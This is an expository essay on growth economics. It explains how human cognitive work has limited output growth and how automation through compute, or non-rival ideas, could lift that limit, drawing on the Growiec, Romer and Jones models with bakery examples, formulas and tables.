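# Human cognitive work as the limit on software growth, and how automation and shared ideas could lift it

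## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies what keeps an economy's output growing over time. Its standard models, which descend from Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, divide the inputs to production into capital and labor. In *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019), Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, instead divides them into hardware, which is everything that performs physical action, and software, which is the information that directs the action. Workers provide both, through their muscles and brains, and so do robots, through their motors and programs.

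A bakery illustrates the argument. Making bread takes physical work, such as kneading and heating the dough, and instructions about what goes into it, in what amounts and when. The owner can put part of each year's profit into new ovens, but if only people can write recipes and give orders, any ovens beyond what the staff can direct will stand idle. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, describe the industrial economy similarly: engines took over muscle work from about 1800, but until digital computers existed, every instruction still came from a human brain. The supply of instructions could therefore grow only with the number of people, their skill or their shared knowledge. A computer that writes recipes and gives orders would lift that limit, since the owner can buy computers just as she buys ovens. If computers also do the research that leads to better recipes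 and better computers, each advance might speed up the next.

Growiec and colleagues distinguish mechanization, in which machines replace muscle, from automation, in which digital instructions replace human thought. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced muscle, is poor evidence, in either direction, about what happens when machines replace thought. People often take comfort from the new jobs that appeared then as old ones vanished, but those jobs were largely ones that needed thinking.

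### Three meanings of "software"

In Growiec's model, "software" covers far more than in ordinary speech. It includes the recipe in a baker's head, the order she calls across the room, the layout of the production line and the program in the oven's controller. Growiec and colleagues even count the gain from a more precise tool as an advance in software, because the tool makes the action more accurate without increasing the amount of action. "Instructions" is a less confusing name for the whole category.

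"Digital software" is the part of the instructions that computers supply. It covers all computer programs, including spreadsheets, operating systems, the bakery's stock-keeping program and AI. The computers that run these programs count as hardware, like the ovens, and their capacity for calculation is called compute.

AI algorithms, a still narrower group, are programs that improve with experience and data. Automation began before they existed, and Growiec and colleagues do not treat them as a separate revolution. In their account, an AI system has the same economic function as a payroll program, giving instructions to programmable machines, but it can do so for work that nobody could reduce to a fixed routine.

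Confusing these meanings can throw an estimate far off. Software in the accountant's sense, the programs that firms and households pay for, makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on recent work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Making all of it free would help only a little. Human thinking is a far larger input. In one illustrative calculation in the post, Jones assumes that all cognitive labor makes up half of the inputs to production.

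### Recipes, ovens and bakers

A second bakery needs its own ovens and staff, but it can use the same recipe as the first. Economists call the oven a rival good because one bakery can't use it while another does, and the recipe a non-rival good because any number of bakeries can follow it at once.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this distinction, and won a Nobel prize for it in 2018. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. A second factory and another 100 workers would double the amount of storage produced, since both factories can use the same design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and so designed a 30-megabyte disk, output would have tripled. Economists use the term increasing returns to scale for cases like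 this, where doubling every input, ideas included, more than doubles output.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Even small ideas count. Romer's example, in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, is the redesign of coffee cups so that one lid fits small, medium and large.

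Romer contrasts a design with a skill, such as the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, training a second person takes as much effort as training the first, and the skill is lost when that person dies. Each person can therefore accumulate only a limited amount of skill, while there is no such limit on the number of ideas a society can accumulate.

A design has to be stored on paper or a disk, but copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it, and Romer's argument depends only on that difference. He had already made this point when a reader of Growiec's plain-language summary, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, objected that software is never truly disembodied. A non-rival idea is also not necessarily free for everyone to use. The owner of a recipe can restrict its use by keeping it secret or patenting it, even though the same recipe could serve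 everyone.

The bakery's instructions mix the two kinds of good, and much of the later dispute depends on this. The recipe for rye bread is non-rival, but the hour a baker spends reading it, looking at the dough and deciding to lower the heat is as rival as an oven. Applying an idea by machine also uses something rival, because every running copy of a program occupies a computer, even though copying the program costs almost nothing.

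### Why a scarce input caps output

If each batch of bread needs one oven and one order, a bakery with 1,000 ovens and 100 orders produces 100 batches and leaves 900 ovens unused. Another 1,000 ovens would add nothing, but another 100 orders would double output. The core of the claim that human thinking limited growth is the same argument, with machines of any kind in place of ovens and instructions in place of orders.

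Ovens and orders are complements in this example because the scarcer of the two limits what the bakery can make. Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes, since plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. Many pairs of inputs lie between these extremes, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If orders become 10 percent more expensive relative to ovens and the bakery then uses about 5 percent more ovens per order, the elasticity is 0.5. Inputs count as complements when the elasticity is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1.

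The number matters more than its dry definition suggests. The usual formula for output *Y* from machines *X* and instructions *S*, with equal weight on each and a constant elasticity σ, is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}S^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

At σ = 0 it reduces to the smaller of the two inputs, as in the bakery, and at σ = 1 to the square root of their product. Holding instructions at 100 and letting machines multiply gives these outputs:

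| Elasticity σ | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | 1,000,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 182 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 433 | 255,025 |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, adding machines can raise output only up to a ceiling, which disappears at 1 and above. That ceiling can be low or fairly high, depending on the elasticity. In the calculation by Jones mentioned above, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of all inputs, and total output rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, with thinking as the abundant input and everything else held fixed. Output doubles in the same experiment if the elasticity is 0.5, so the 19 percent figure depends on assuming a low elasticity.

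*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains this limit through what it calls weak links. In its model, production requires many different tasks. If a firm could do every task but one in infinite quantity, its output would still be no larger than its output of the remaining task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the desktop computer as an example. Each of us has access to about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times as productive, because although computers invert matrices very quickly, a person still has to decide which ones are worth inverting.

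In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can substitute for a person within a task, but the tasks that machines do complement the tasks that people still do. Growiec and colleagues describe the same thing with a job in two steps. Suppose a program can draw up a bakery's daily baking list, but only a baker can judge whether the dough has risen. The bakery can sell no more bread than the baker has time to check, however many lists the program produces. Once a machine can also judge the dough, the complementarity disappears.

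This is why the difference between partial and full automation matters so much. Under partial automation, at least one essential task still needs a person. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that people and machines would switch from complements to substitutes under full automation, when no essential task needs a person. The switch could be abrupt even if the technical progress behind it were smooth, because the last essential task matters as much as all those before it.

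### A higher level or a faster rate

The claim that AI will raise output can mean two different things. One is a one-time increase, which economists call a level effect. If a bakery buys an oven that bakes twice as fast, its output doubles once and then grows no faster than before, though from a higher starting point. A textbook example, from Macmillan, is a country that starts to save more. It grows quickly for a while, then slows as the economy settles at a higher income.

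The 19 percent gain in Jones's calculation is also a level effect. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would look like a boom at the time, but it would add nothing to growth after that.

A lasting change in the growth rate compounds, so a single gain of 19 percent soon looks small next to it. In the Econlib article, Romer estimates how many years income takes to double by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. India's income per person grew at 1.8 percent a year between 1950 and 1975, which doubles income in 40 years. China's grew at almost 6 percent a year between 1975 and 2000, which doubles it in 12. Over 40 years, income doubles at the slower rate and grows to about eight times its starting level at the faster one.

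In the boldest version of the argument, the growth rate itself keeps rising because automated research improves the machines that do the research. Evidence of a level effect, such as a program that saves bakers an hour a day, does not show that the growth rate has increased, and evidence of a higher growth rate does not show that it will keep rising.

### Two ways past the limit

In the bakery with 1,000 ovens, ten office workers each write 10 orders a day, so the ovens receive 100 orders a day. The owner could hire 90 more people, but an economy cannot get richer per head this way, because the extra people who write orders also share the bread.

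She could instead buy computers that write orders. If each matches one clerk, 90 of them bring the total to 1,000 and every oven is busy. When she adds ovens she adds computers, so the number of orders depends on the amount of compute rather than the number of staff. This removes the limit because compute, unlike the number of human brains, can grow faster than the population, a point Growiec and Prettner stress. It also depends on the strong assumption, made by Growiec and colleagues, that no physical obstacle prevents digital software from doing any cognitive task a person can do. If computers can't do one essential task, such as checking the dough, the baker who does it is again the limit.

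Or somebody could think of a better way to plan. With a well-designed order sheet, for example, each clerk writes 100 orders a day instead of 10. The design is non-rival, so all ten clerks can use it at once, and the bakery reaches 1,000 orders a day with no computer and no new staff. While people did all the thinking, growth in rich countries had to come largely from gains like this one. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) traces the insight that ideas are non-rival back to Thomas Jefferson, who compared receiving an idea to lighting a candle from someone else's without dimming it.

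But the order sheet raises the bakery's limit only once. To direct 10,000 ovens, the bakery needs another idea as good as the last, and someone or something has to produce it. If only people can, the number of people may still limit growth by limiting how quickly new ideas are found. If machines can both apply old ideas and find new ones, automation also supplies the shared ideas, and the prospect of self-reinforcing growth depends on this combination.

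Several kinds of evidence bear on whether this would happen. Growth models show what follows from a given elasticity or a given difficulty of finding new ideas, but their results are reliable only if those inputs are accurate. National statistics can show how far digital software has already replaced human thought, and whether growth sped up as it did. The most precise data on machines improving machines come from AI research itself, where analysts can compare progress with the staff and compute used to achieve it. Experimenters have given AI tools to some workers but not others, which isolates the effect on particular tasks. Company records and surveys cover real work on a larger scale, but they provide weaker evidence about cause.

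## A growth model in which instructions depend on population or on compute

The hardware–software model puts both ways past the limit, computers and shared ideas, into one production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from the amounts of its inputs. Growiec released the first version in February 2019 and was still using the formula seven years later, in the lecture slides *Economics of Transformative AI* (2026):

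$$Y=F(X,S)=F\big(\zeta N+K,\;A(hN+\psi\chi K)\big).$$

*Y* is output, *X* is hardware and *S* is instructions. *F* is any formula in which more of either input raises output, neither input produces anything alone, and the two are complements. Growiec and colleagues don't specify how strongly the inputs complement each other, but they assume that doubling the workers and the machines, with the stock of ideas unchanged, doubles output.

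### What the symbols stand for

Hardware is the physical work of people, *ζN*, plus machines, *K*. Instructions come either from people, *AhN*, or from computers, *AψχK*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Rival? | Can it grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of workers | Yes | Only with the population |
| *ζ* | Physical work per worker, in units of machine work | Yes | No |
| *K* | Machines of all kinds, computers included | Yes | Yes, even per worker |
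| *χ* | Share of *K* that is compute | Not applicable | No, at most 1 |
| *A* | Stock of ideas | No | Yes |
| *h* | Average skill of a worker | Yes | No |
| *ψ* | Algorithmic skill: how well programs can do the tasks described in *A* | No, since copies cost almost nothing | No |

*N* and *K* appear twice because workers and programmable machines each supply both hardware and instructions. *A* appears once but multiplies both sources of instructions, since a person and a program can follow the same recipe. Growiec and colleagues present this as their departure from Romer's theory, in which only people put ideas to use. If programs can follow only some of the recipes, the model can account for this with a lower *ψ* relative to *h*.

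Both kinds of skill have a ceiling. For programs, it is the best possible code. Human skill probably stops far below that, because nobody can rewire a brain to think more efficiently and extra schooling brings diminishing returns. With a constant population, only *K* and *A* can keep growing, and the main results follow from where they appear in the model.

The formula also separates mechanization, in which *K* replaces *ζN* in the first input, from automation, in which *AψχK* replaces *AhN* in the second. Growiec's *Industry 4.0?* (2023) compares an excavator with Microsoft Excel. The excavator replaces the muscles of a man with a shovel, but it needs an operator, whose decisions now move far more earth. Excel replaces arithmetic that a clerk used to do in his head, but a manager still decides what to do about the totals.

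Either machine therefore looks to its user like a tool that makes thinking more valuable, and the difference appears only when the process is complete. Growiec and colleagues address the old question of whether machines will replace people as they replaced horses. They answer that machines replaced people as a source of muscle power long ago but have not yet replaced them as thinkers.

### What ran short before computers

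Even with unlimited instructions, one unit of hardware can produce at most *a* units of output. In the equal-weight formula used earlier for machines and instructions, *a* is 1 when the elasticity is 0 and 2 when it is 0.5.

Before engines, the hardware consisted of muscle and land. Growiec and colleagues treat land as a fixed quantity, small relative to total physical labor, so output per worker comes to roughly

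$$\frac{Y}{N}\approx F(\zeta,Ah)\le a\zeta .$$

The ceiling *aζ* does not depend on *A*, so better knowledge of soil and seed could move farmers closer to it but not past it. Even complete knowledge would not have given them more physical strength or more land.

Engines removed that ceiling because their owners could add machines without adding people. Once there are enough machines, *ζN* is negligible next to *K*, and output is about *F(K, AhN)*. This is the textbook model of capital and labor, in which ideas make labor more productive.

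Machines alone cannot keep such an economy growing. Suppose *A* is constant and owners spend a fixed share of output on new machines. As machines increase relative to the instructions available to direct them, each new machine adds less output than the last. Eventually the yearly spending only replaces machines that wear out, and output per worker stops rising. If *A* instead grows by 2 percent a year, each worker can direct 2 percent more machinery every year, so machines per worker and output per worker both grow at 2 percent. In the long run, output per worker grows at the same rate as *A*. Human cognitive work is the limit because every idea has to pass through somebody's head before it directs anything. A larger population does not raise output per worker here, because the extra workers also share the output.

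### Copying, and why compute becomes the next limit

Computers change the result because *K* now supplies instructions as well as physical action. The number of instructions it supplies depends on copying. Suppose a programmer writes a program that judges dough from a photograph. Copies cost almost nothing, so a chain of bakeries with 1,000 computers can run the program on all of them at once, and it can double the amount of dough judged by buying another 1,000 computers. If the programmer improves the program, every computer can run the new version the same day.

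A master baker's skill does not spread this way because, as Romer pointed out, each person has to learn a skill afresh. Growiec and Prettner likewise contrast code, which can run on all available hardware, with a brain's abilities, which nobody can copy to another person or device. The formula therefore multiplies algorithmic skill by the whole stock of compute, and human skill by the number of people. The assumption that code can run on all available hardware is generous, since the basic model ignores patents, licenses and other rules that let a program's owner restrict copying.

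Once digital instructions far outnumber human ones, *K* dominates both inputs, and output is approximately

$$Y\approx K\cdot F(1,A\psi\chi).$$

Doubling *K* now doubles both the machines and the instructions that direct them, so the returns to adding machines no longer fall. Suppose that every 100 units of hardware produce 40 units of output a year, that owners reinvest a quarter of that output, and that 5 percent of the hardware wears out each year. After a year, the stock rises from 100 to 105, and output rises from 40 to 42. The economy keeps growing at 5 percent a year without new workers or new ideas. The growth rate is *sa* − *δ*, where *s* is the share of output that owners reinvest, *δ* is the share of hardware that wears out each year, and *a* is output per unit of hardware, which is highest when instructions are abundant.

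Better ideas still raise output, but by less and less. As *A* rises, output approaches a ceiling, *aK*, that only more hardware can raise. Growiec and colleagues therefore predict that compute will be the next limit on growth. Their equation supports a wider claim, because *K* includes every machine, so a bakery with unlimited digital orders would run out of ovens as well as computers. Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, names "compute and robots" as the limit, which is closer to what the equation implies.

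Growiec and colleagues expect growth in such an economy to rise toward the rate at which compute accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with 2 to 3 percent for world output. They base this figure on Moore's Law, the long-run trend toward more powerful chips. The figure is less precise than it looks, because elsewhere in the paper they cite the same study for growth of 58 percent a year in general-purpose computing capacity since the 1980s.

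A more serious problem is that the growth formula alone does not produce the 20 to 30 percent figure. In the example above, growth of 25 percent would require hardware to be three times as productive, or owners to reinvest three-quarters of all output. Compute has grown quickly largely because the same money bought more of it each year. The equation for *K* leaves out this fall in price, since one unit of reinvested output always becomes one unit of hardware. The model does predict that growth would come to depend on hardware, but the 20 to 30 percent is an extrapolation added to it.

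The model's implication for incomes is easier to check. When inputs are complements, most of the income goes to the scarcer one. By this reasoning, income shifted first toward farm labor and land, then toward the owners of machines, and later, from the late nineteenth century, toward people with skills. Growiec expects it to shift next to the owners of digital software, and after that to the owners of compute and robots. If compute ever becomes the limit, he and his colleagues expect firms to look for a new kind of programmable hardware that would lift that limit, perhaps using quantum computing or fusion power.

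### How one human-only step changes the result

The production function adds people's instructions to those of computers, as if either could always replace the other. This amounts to assuming full automation. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline excludes essential tasks that machines cannot do, and they drop this assumption when they fit the model to US data.

In the more general version in *Industry 4.0?*, the two kinds of instructions can be either substitutes or complements. As the number of machines per worker grows without limit, the supply of instructions approaches one of two values:

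$$S\approx c\,A\psi\chi K\ \ \text{(full automation)},\qquad S\approx d\,AhN\ \ \text{(partial automation)},$$

where *c* and *d* are constants. Under full automation, instructions depend on compute. Under partial automation, they depend on population, much as they did before computers existed. Digital software can still raise output in that case, by making *d* larger, but it does so only once.

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows how a single step can determine which of the two applies. Its model formalizes the earlier two-step example of the baking list and the dough check. People and machines are substitutes within each step, but the steps complement each other.

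Suppose every complete order in a bakery takes one instruction about what to bake and one about whether the dough is ready. People supply a constant 100 instructions a day. Computers supply 1 a day at first, and the number they supply grows by 40 percent a year. The table shows the number of instructions that end up in complete orders.

| Year | Digital instructions | Total if machines can do both steps | Total if only people can judge dough |
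|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 29 | 129 | 129 |
| 14 | 111 | 211 | 200 |
| 20 | 837 | 937 | 200 |
| 30 | 24,201 | 24,301 | 200 |

The two totals are identical for the first 13 years. As programs take over the planning, the staff move to judging the dough, so each digital instruction frees a human one for that step. By year 14 all the planners have moved. From then on, extra digital instructions can't free any more staff, so the total stays at 200. If good planning can partly make up for hasty judging, the cap is higher, and the bakery approaches it gradually. At an elasticity of 0.5 between the steps, for instance, the cap is 400.

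Growiec derives the same switch algebraically. People and machines are perfect substitutes in the task as a whole up to a threshold, and complements past it. Smooth gains from automation can therefore continue for a long time whether or not human work eventually limits growth, because the limit has no effect until machines have taken over every step they can do.

The opposite mistake is to assume that because people and machines complement each other today, they always will. Suppose that machines can do both steps but have a greater advantage over people in planning. Owners will at first use all their machines for planning and leave the dough to people, which makes people and machines complements for a while. Owners will start using machines for the dough only when planning is so abundant that more of it is almost worthless, and then people and machines become substitutes again. While they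 are complements, workers' share of income rises, just as it would if machines could never judge dough.

If the second step always needs a person, labor's share of income rises toward 100 percent in the long run, and wages rise until they reach a cap. If machines can do both steps, labor's share falls toward zero, and wages stay flat however fast output grows, provided that machines substitute perfectly for people within each step. If substitution is imperfect, wages grow, but more slowly than output.

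Growiec offers Kodak and Instagram as a real example. Kodak automated parts of photography for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram, which let people share pictures with no human labor on the company's side, had a founding team of fifteen, and Facebook bought it in 2012 for more than a billion dollars. The contrast is vivid but imprecise, because users still take the pictures and Instagram's headcount excludes the phone makers' staff. His other example, Amazon's victory over the bookseller Borders, is weaker because people still pack and deliver books.

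An independent model offers better support, reaching a similar result by another route. In the paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, and the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Suppose a baker spends half an hour on each of two tasks, and the quality of each equals the fraction of an hour she spends on it. Her output is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 0.5, she can spend the whole hour on the other, and output doubles to 0.5. Her income can therefore rise under partial automation. Automating one task also changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to automate several at once. Automation could therefore advance in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly.

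Other economists doubt that tasks for people will run out. In the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation displaces workers from old tasks, but new tasks keep appearing that only people can do at first. Growiec replies that this conclusion holds only if machines cannot do the new tasks when they appear. A machine that can learn any task could learn a new one as soon as somebody thinks of it. The disagreement is therefore about what machines will be able to learn, which economic theory can do little to settle.

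### Four possible futures

Growiec and colleagues describe four scenarios. In the first two, full automation is impossible, so human cognitive work remains the limit and growth depends on new ideas. The two differ in how much existing ideas help researchers find more. If doubling the stock of ideas less than doubles the supply of instructions in research, growth slows down indefinitely but never quite stops, which economists call secular stagnation. If it at least doubles that supply, growth can continue at about today's 2 to 3 percent a year, or slightly faster, even with a constant population, as long as research equipment also keeps accumulating. This second scenario is called balanced growth.

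The other two scenarios assume that machines can do every essential task. In "accelerated growth", output keeps pace with compute, which produces the 20 to 30 percent figure. In "technological singularity", a new kind of programmable hardware then replaces today's computers, and growth accelerates again, perhaps by another factor of ten or more. This scenario requires the new hardware to run AI too, because if some essential program could run only on the old computers, they would still limit growth.

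*Industry 4.0?* also allows for knowledge to decay, as some did after the fall of Rome. If automation is only partial and ideas give researchers too little help, even slow decay eventually stops growth, because people come to lose ideas as fast as they find them. Growiec thinks the rate of decay has been close to zero since printed books became common. More important, neither decay nor ideas becoming harder to find changes the long-run growth rate of output in his two scenarios with full automation.

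The model's results therefore depend almost entirely on whether full automation is possible, which the model assumes. Growiec and colleagues treat full automation as their baseline and consider it "quite likely", based on philosophical arguments and surveys of AI experts rather than on the growth equations. Growiec adds that only AI that can handle a wide range of tasks and learn new ones could bring it about. Neither a cooking robot that knows a fixed set of dishes nor a quantum computer without better programs would be enough. He compares such a quantum computer to a new source of energy.

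Full automation is demanding, but it does not require people to become useless or machines to replace them perfectly. Growiec and Prettner point out that accumulating machines can sustain growth without any new ideas if the elasticity of substitution is far enough above 1. The required elasticity depends on the model's other parameters, but it need not be infinite.

### How far the premises hold

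In the model, all technical progress is information. Ideas multiply *S* but never *X*, on the grounds that physical work can vary only in amount, not in quality. A truck that carries a heavier load on the same fuel therefore counts as more *K*, while a better route counts as progress in *A*. Growiec and colleagues justify this rule by thermodynamics. Physical action and computation both take energy, and Landauer's principle gives a theoretical minimum for the energy computation needs. The efficiency of machines therefore cannot improve forever, whereas the number of useful ideas has no known limit.

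That argument is sound for the very long run, but the same paper cites an estimate that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has halved every 1.5 years for 60 years. Those 40 halvings amount to about a trillionfold improvement, so the ultimate limit was no obstacle for two generations, although the paper adds that physical constraints have already slowed the shrinking of chips. Better designs, which are ideas, made those gains possible. Counting the gains as extra machines, as the model does, hides one way ideas can relieve a shortage of hardware. The choice also matters for the forecasts, because full automation leads to explosive growth in the version in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* that lets ideas improve hardware without limit.

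The assumption about energy and data is weaker. Growiec and colleagues assume that both are free and unlimited, or at least cheap enough never to hold back production, and leave a more realistic treatment to later research. Growiec and Prettner list several things that could slow the growth of compute, including the supply of energy, the quality of the electric grid, cooling and the limits of chip manufacture, but assume that enough investment will solve these problems. If it does not, electricity becomes a limit for the same reason human thought was, because a second data center adds nothing if there is only enough power for the first.

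Investment also takes time, and investors have to be willing. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Colossus, an xAI computer cluster whose second phase required nearly $10 billion of hardware. Epoch AI expects a thousandfold increase in compute to cost at least a thousand times more, which, starting from Colossus, would mean some $10 trillion. Since nobody knows what such a machine would earn, Epoch AI considers an all-at-once expansion highly unlikely. This casts doubt on how soon output could grow as fast as compute has in the past, but less on whether growth would eventually depend on compute.

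For the industrial era, dividing the economy into energy and information adds little to the older division into capital and labor. If machines do all physical work (*ζ* = 0) and there are no computers (*χ* = 0), the formula becomes *Y = F(K, AhN)*, which economists had been using for decades. If people also do some physical work, it becomes another familiar model, in which machines replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more valuable. The contrast between full and partial automation does not need the new categories either, since Growiec derived it in 2021 from people and programmable machines alone.

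The division matters once computers supply most of the instructions. In the 2021 model, better programs make machines more productive, so under full automation they could keep output growing even if nobody built another machine. In the hardware–software model they cannot, because instructions still need something physical to carry them out. A bakery with ten ovens, for example, can bake only what those ovens hold, however good its software is. The hardware–software model is more realistic, but its categories are hard to measure. National accounts record what a firm pays a baker, but not how much of that pay is for physical work and how much is for judgment. They also record the price of a programmable oven without separating the hardware from the software.

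## Why shared ideas do not by themselves end the dependence on people

In the hardware–software model, a growing stock of ideas lets each worker direct more and more machinery. If new ideas kept coming at a steady pace, human thinking would hardly limit growth, even with a constant population. Growth theorists disagree about whether a fixed number of people could keep up that pace.

### Romer's case for steady growth

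The increasing returns in Romer's disk-drive example apply to a whole economy too. Suppose output equals ideas times workers, and every worker has the same machines. If a country doubles only its workers and machines, output per worker stays the same. If it also doubles its ideas, output quadruples and output per worker doubles. The gain is smaller if ideas matter less than they do in this formula.

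Romer also needed an equation for how new ideas arise. In simplified notation it is

$$\dot A=c\,R\,A,$$

where *Ȧ* is the yearly addition to the stock of ideas, *R* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The growth rate of ideas, *Ȧ/A*, is therefore *cR*. If 1,000 researchers add 2 percent to the stock this year, the same 1,000 will add 2 percent next year and every year after that. A constant population can get richer forever.

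*A* appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on earlier work. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who had the same amount of schooling 100 years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can use what other engineers have discovered since. Patents do not prevent this. The inventor of a widget can stop others from selling widgets, but anyone may study the patent application and learn something that helps them design a "wodget".

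Steady growth requires research productivity to rise in exact proportion to the stock of ideas, and Romer chose that proportion largely because it made the algebra easier. He called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If each addition to knowledge helped researchers less than the one before, growth would slow. Romer thought only evidence could settle whether this happens, and in 1990 he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

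### How growth comes to depend on population

Romer's equation also implies that 2,000 researchers would produce growth of 4 percent, and this is easier to test. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts it. Research staffs had grown many times over, while growth rates had not risen. Jones kept the non-rival ideas and changed the equation that produces them. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a version equivalent to

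$$\dot A=R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The exponent *λ* is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. If two test kitchens work on the same gluten-free loaf, for example, doubling the researchers less than doubles the new ideas. The parameter *β* measures how fast ideas become harder to find. At *β* = 0 and *λ* = 1, the equation is Romer's. At *β* = 1, a given research staff adds the same amount to the stock of ideas every year, so the stock's percentage growth rate falls. When *β* is above 1, the amount added each year also falls as the stock grows.

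The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas:

$$g=\frac{\dot A}{A}=\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

This rate can be constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, the top grows at *λn* and the bottom at *βg*. Setting the two equal gives

$$g=\frac{\lambda n}{\beta}.$$

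Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

Jones finds the US data roughly consistent with a *β* of 3 if researchers do not duplicate each other's work (*λ* = 1). With the same *λ*, a *β* of 3.1 and 1 percent more researchers each year, the stock of ideas grows by 0.32 percent a year and takes more than 200 years to double.

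If the number of researchers is constant, *n* is zero and so is long-run growth. Ideas keep coming, but the growth rate halves each time the stock rises by about 25 percent, because 1.25 to the power 3.1 is about 2. Starting from growth of 1 percent a year, the equation gives this path:

| Years from start | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 1.25 |
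| 97 | 0.25% | 1.56 |
| 226 | 0.125% | 1.96 |

Each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Living standards still rise without limit, but after a few generations hardly anybody would notice the improvement.

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only until everyone who could do research is doing it. In the long run, *n* is therefore the population growth rate. The relevant population is that of all the countries that produce ideas, because countries such as Luxembourg and Singapore also use ideas from abroad. A country's economy can keep growing while its population shrinks, as long as research elsewhere expands.

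### What a shrinking population would do

The number of people may fall rather than level off. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites 2019 United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. He works out what happens to growth if the population of the whole idea-producing world falls by a constant percentage each year.

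The stock of ideas then rises toward a ceiling and stops. If *g*₀ is the initial growth rate of ideas and *η* is the yearly rate at which the population falls, the ceiling relative to today's stock is

$$\frac{A^{*}}{A_0}=\left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With *β* = 3, *λ* = 1, and both rates at 1 percent, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Income per person would end up about 60 percent higher than today and then stagnate while the population dwindled, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet. When he allows for some duplicated research, with a correspondingly lower *β*, the gain in income is about 90 percent.

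A ceiling exists because the remaining supply of research is finite. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, all future generations together will supply only as much work as today's population would in a century. By Jones's formula, growth would be below 0.3 percent a year after 50 years.

Under Romer's more generous assumption (*β* = 0) and with the same two rates, income still stagnates after rising to 2.7 times its present level. Endless growth requires a constant population in Romer's model and a growing one in Jones's, so neither model produces it when the population shrinks.

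A smaller population would have more machines per person, at least at first, and some economists have built models in which this alone keeps incomes rising. Jones replies that this would require the population to shrink faster than machines wear out. Plausible rates of population decline are about 1 percent a year or less, while machines wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more. Even if machines did accumulate, each new one would add less output than the last wherever machines and workers are complements, as in the bakery with idle ovens.

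Jones finds that governments can restore lasting growth by paying people to have more children, if they do so early enough. In his calibration, it is too late once growth in ideas has slowed below about 0.1 percent a year. By then society has so much knowledge relative to its population that an additional person's ideas add almost nothing, and the best policy itself leads to a shrinking population. The exact threshold depends on assumptions about how much parents value children, which are hard to check.

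Jones does not offer any of this as a forecast, since families or groups that have many children may come to make up more of the population, and people may live much longer. He assumes that knowledge, once found, is never lost. If it decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall instead of leveling off.

### More research from the same population

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. This is far more than *λn/β* would give, so it seems at first to contradict the theory. Jones divides that growth among its sources as follows.

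| Source | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people with jobs | 0.2 |

By this count, population growth accounts for less than a fifth of the total. The most common replies to the theory are that a society can put more of its people into research and educate them better, and these are the largest sources of growth in the count. They did drive past growth, but each has an upper limit, so each produces a level effect. If all of them were exhausted, growth would fall to the 0.3 points that come from population.

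The split is rough because Jones could not separately observe how much research effort grew and how much income rises with research effort. He assumed that income rises with the cube root of the number of researchers, and so inferred that the share of people in research grew by 2 percent a year. He also suspects that official figures miss much research, such as the effort of starting a firm. A different assumption would shift points between the first and third rows, but the upper limits would remain.

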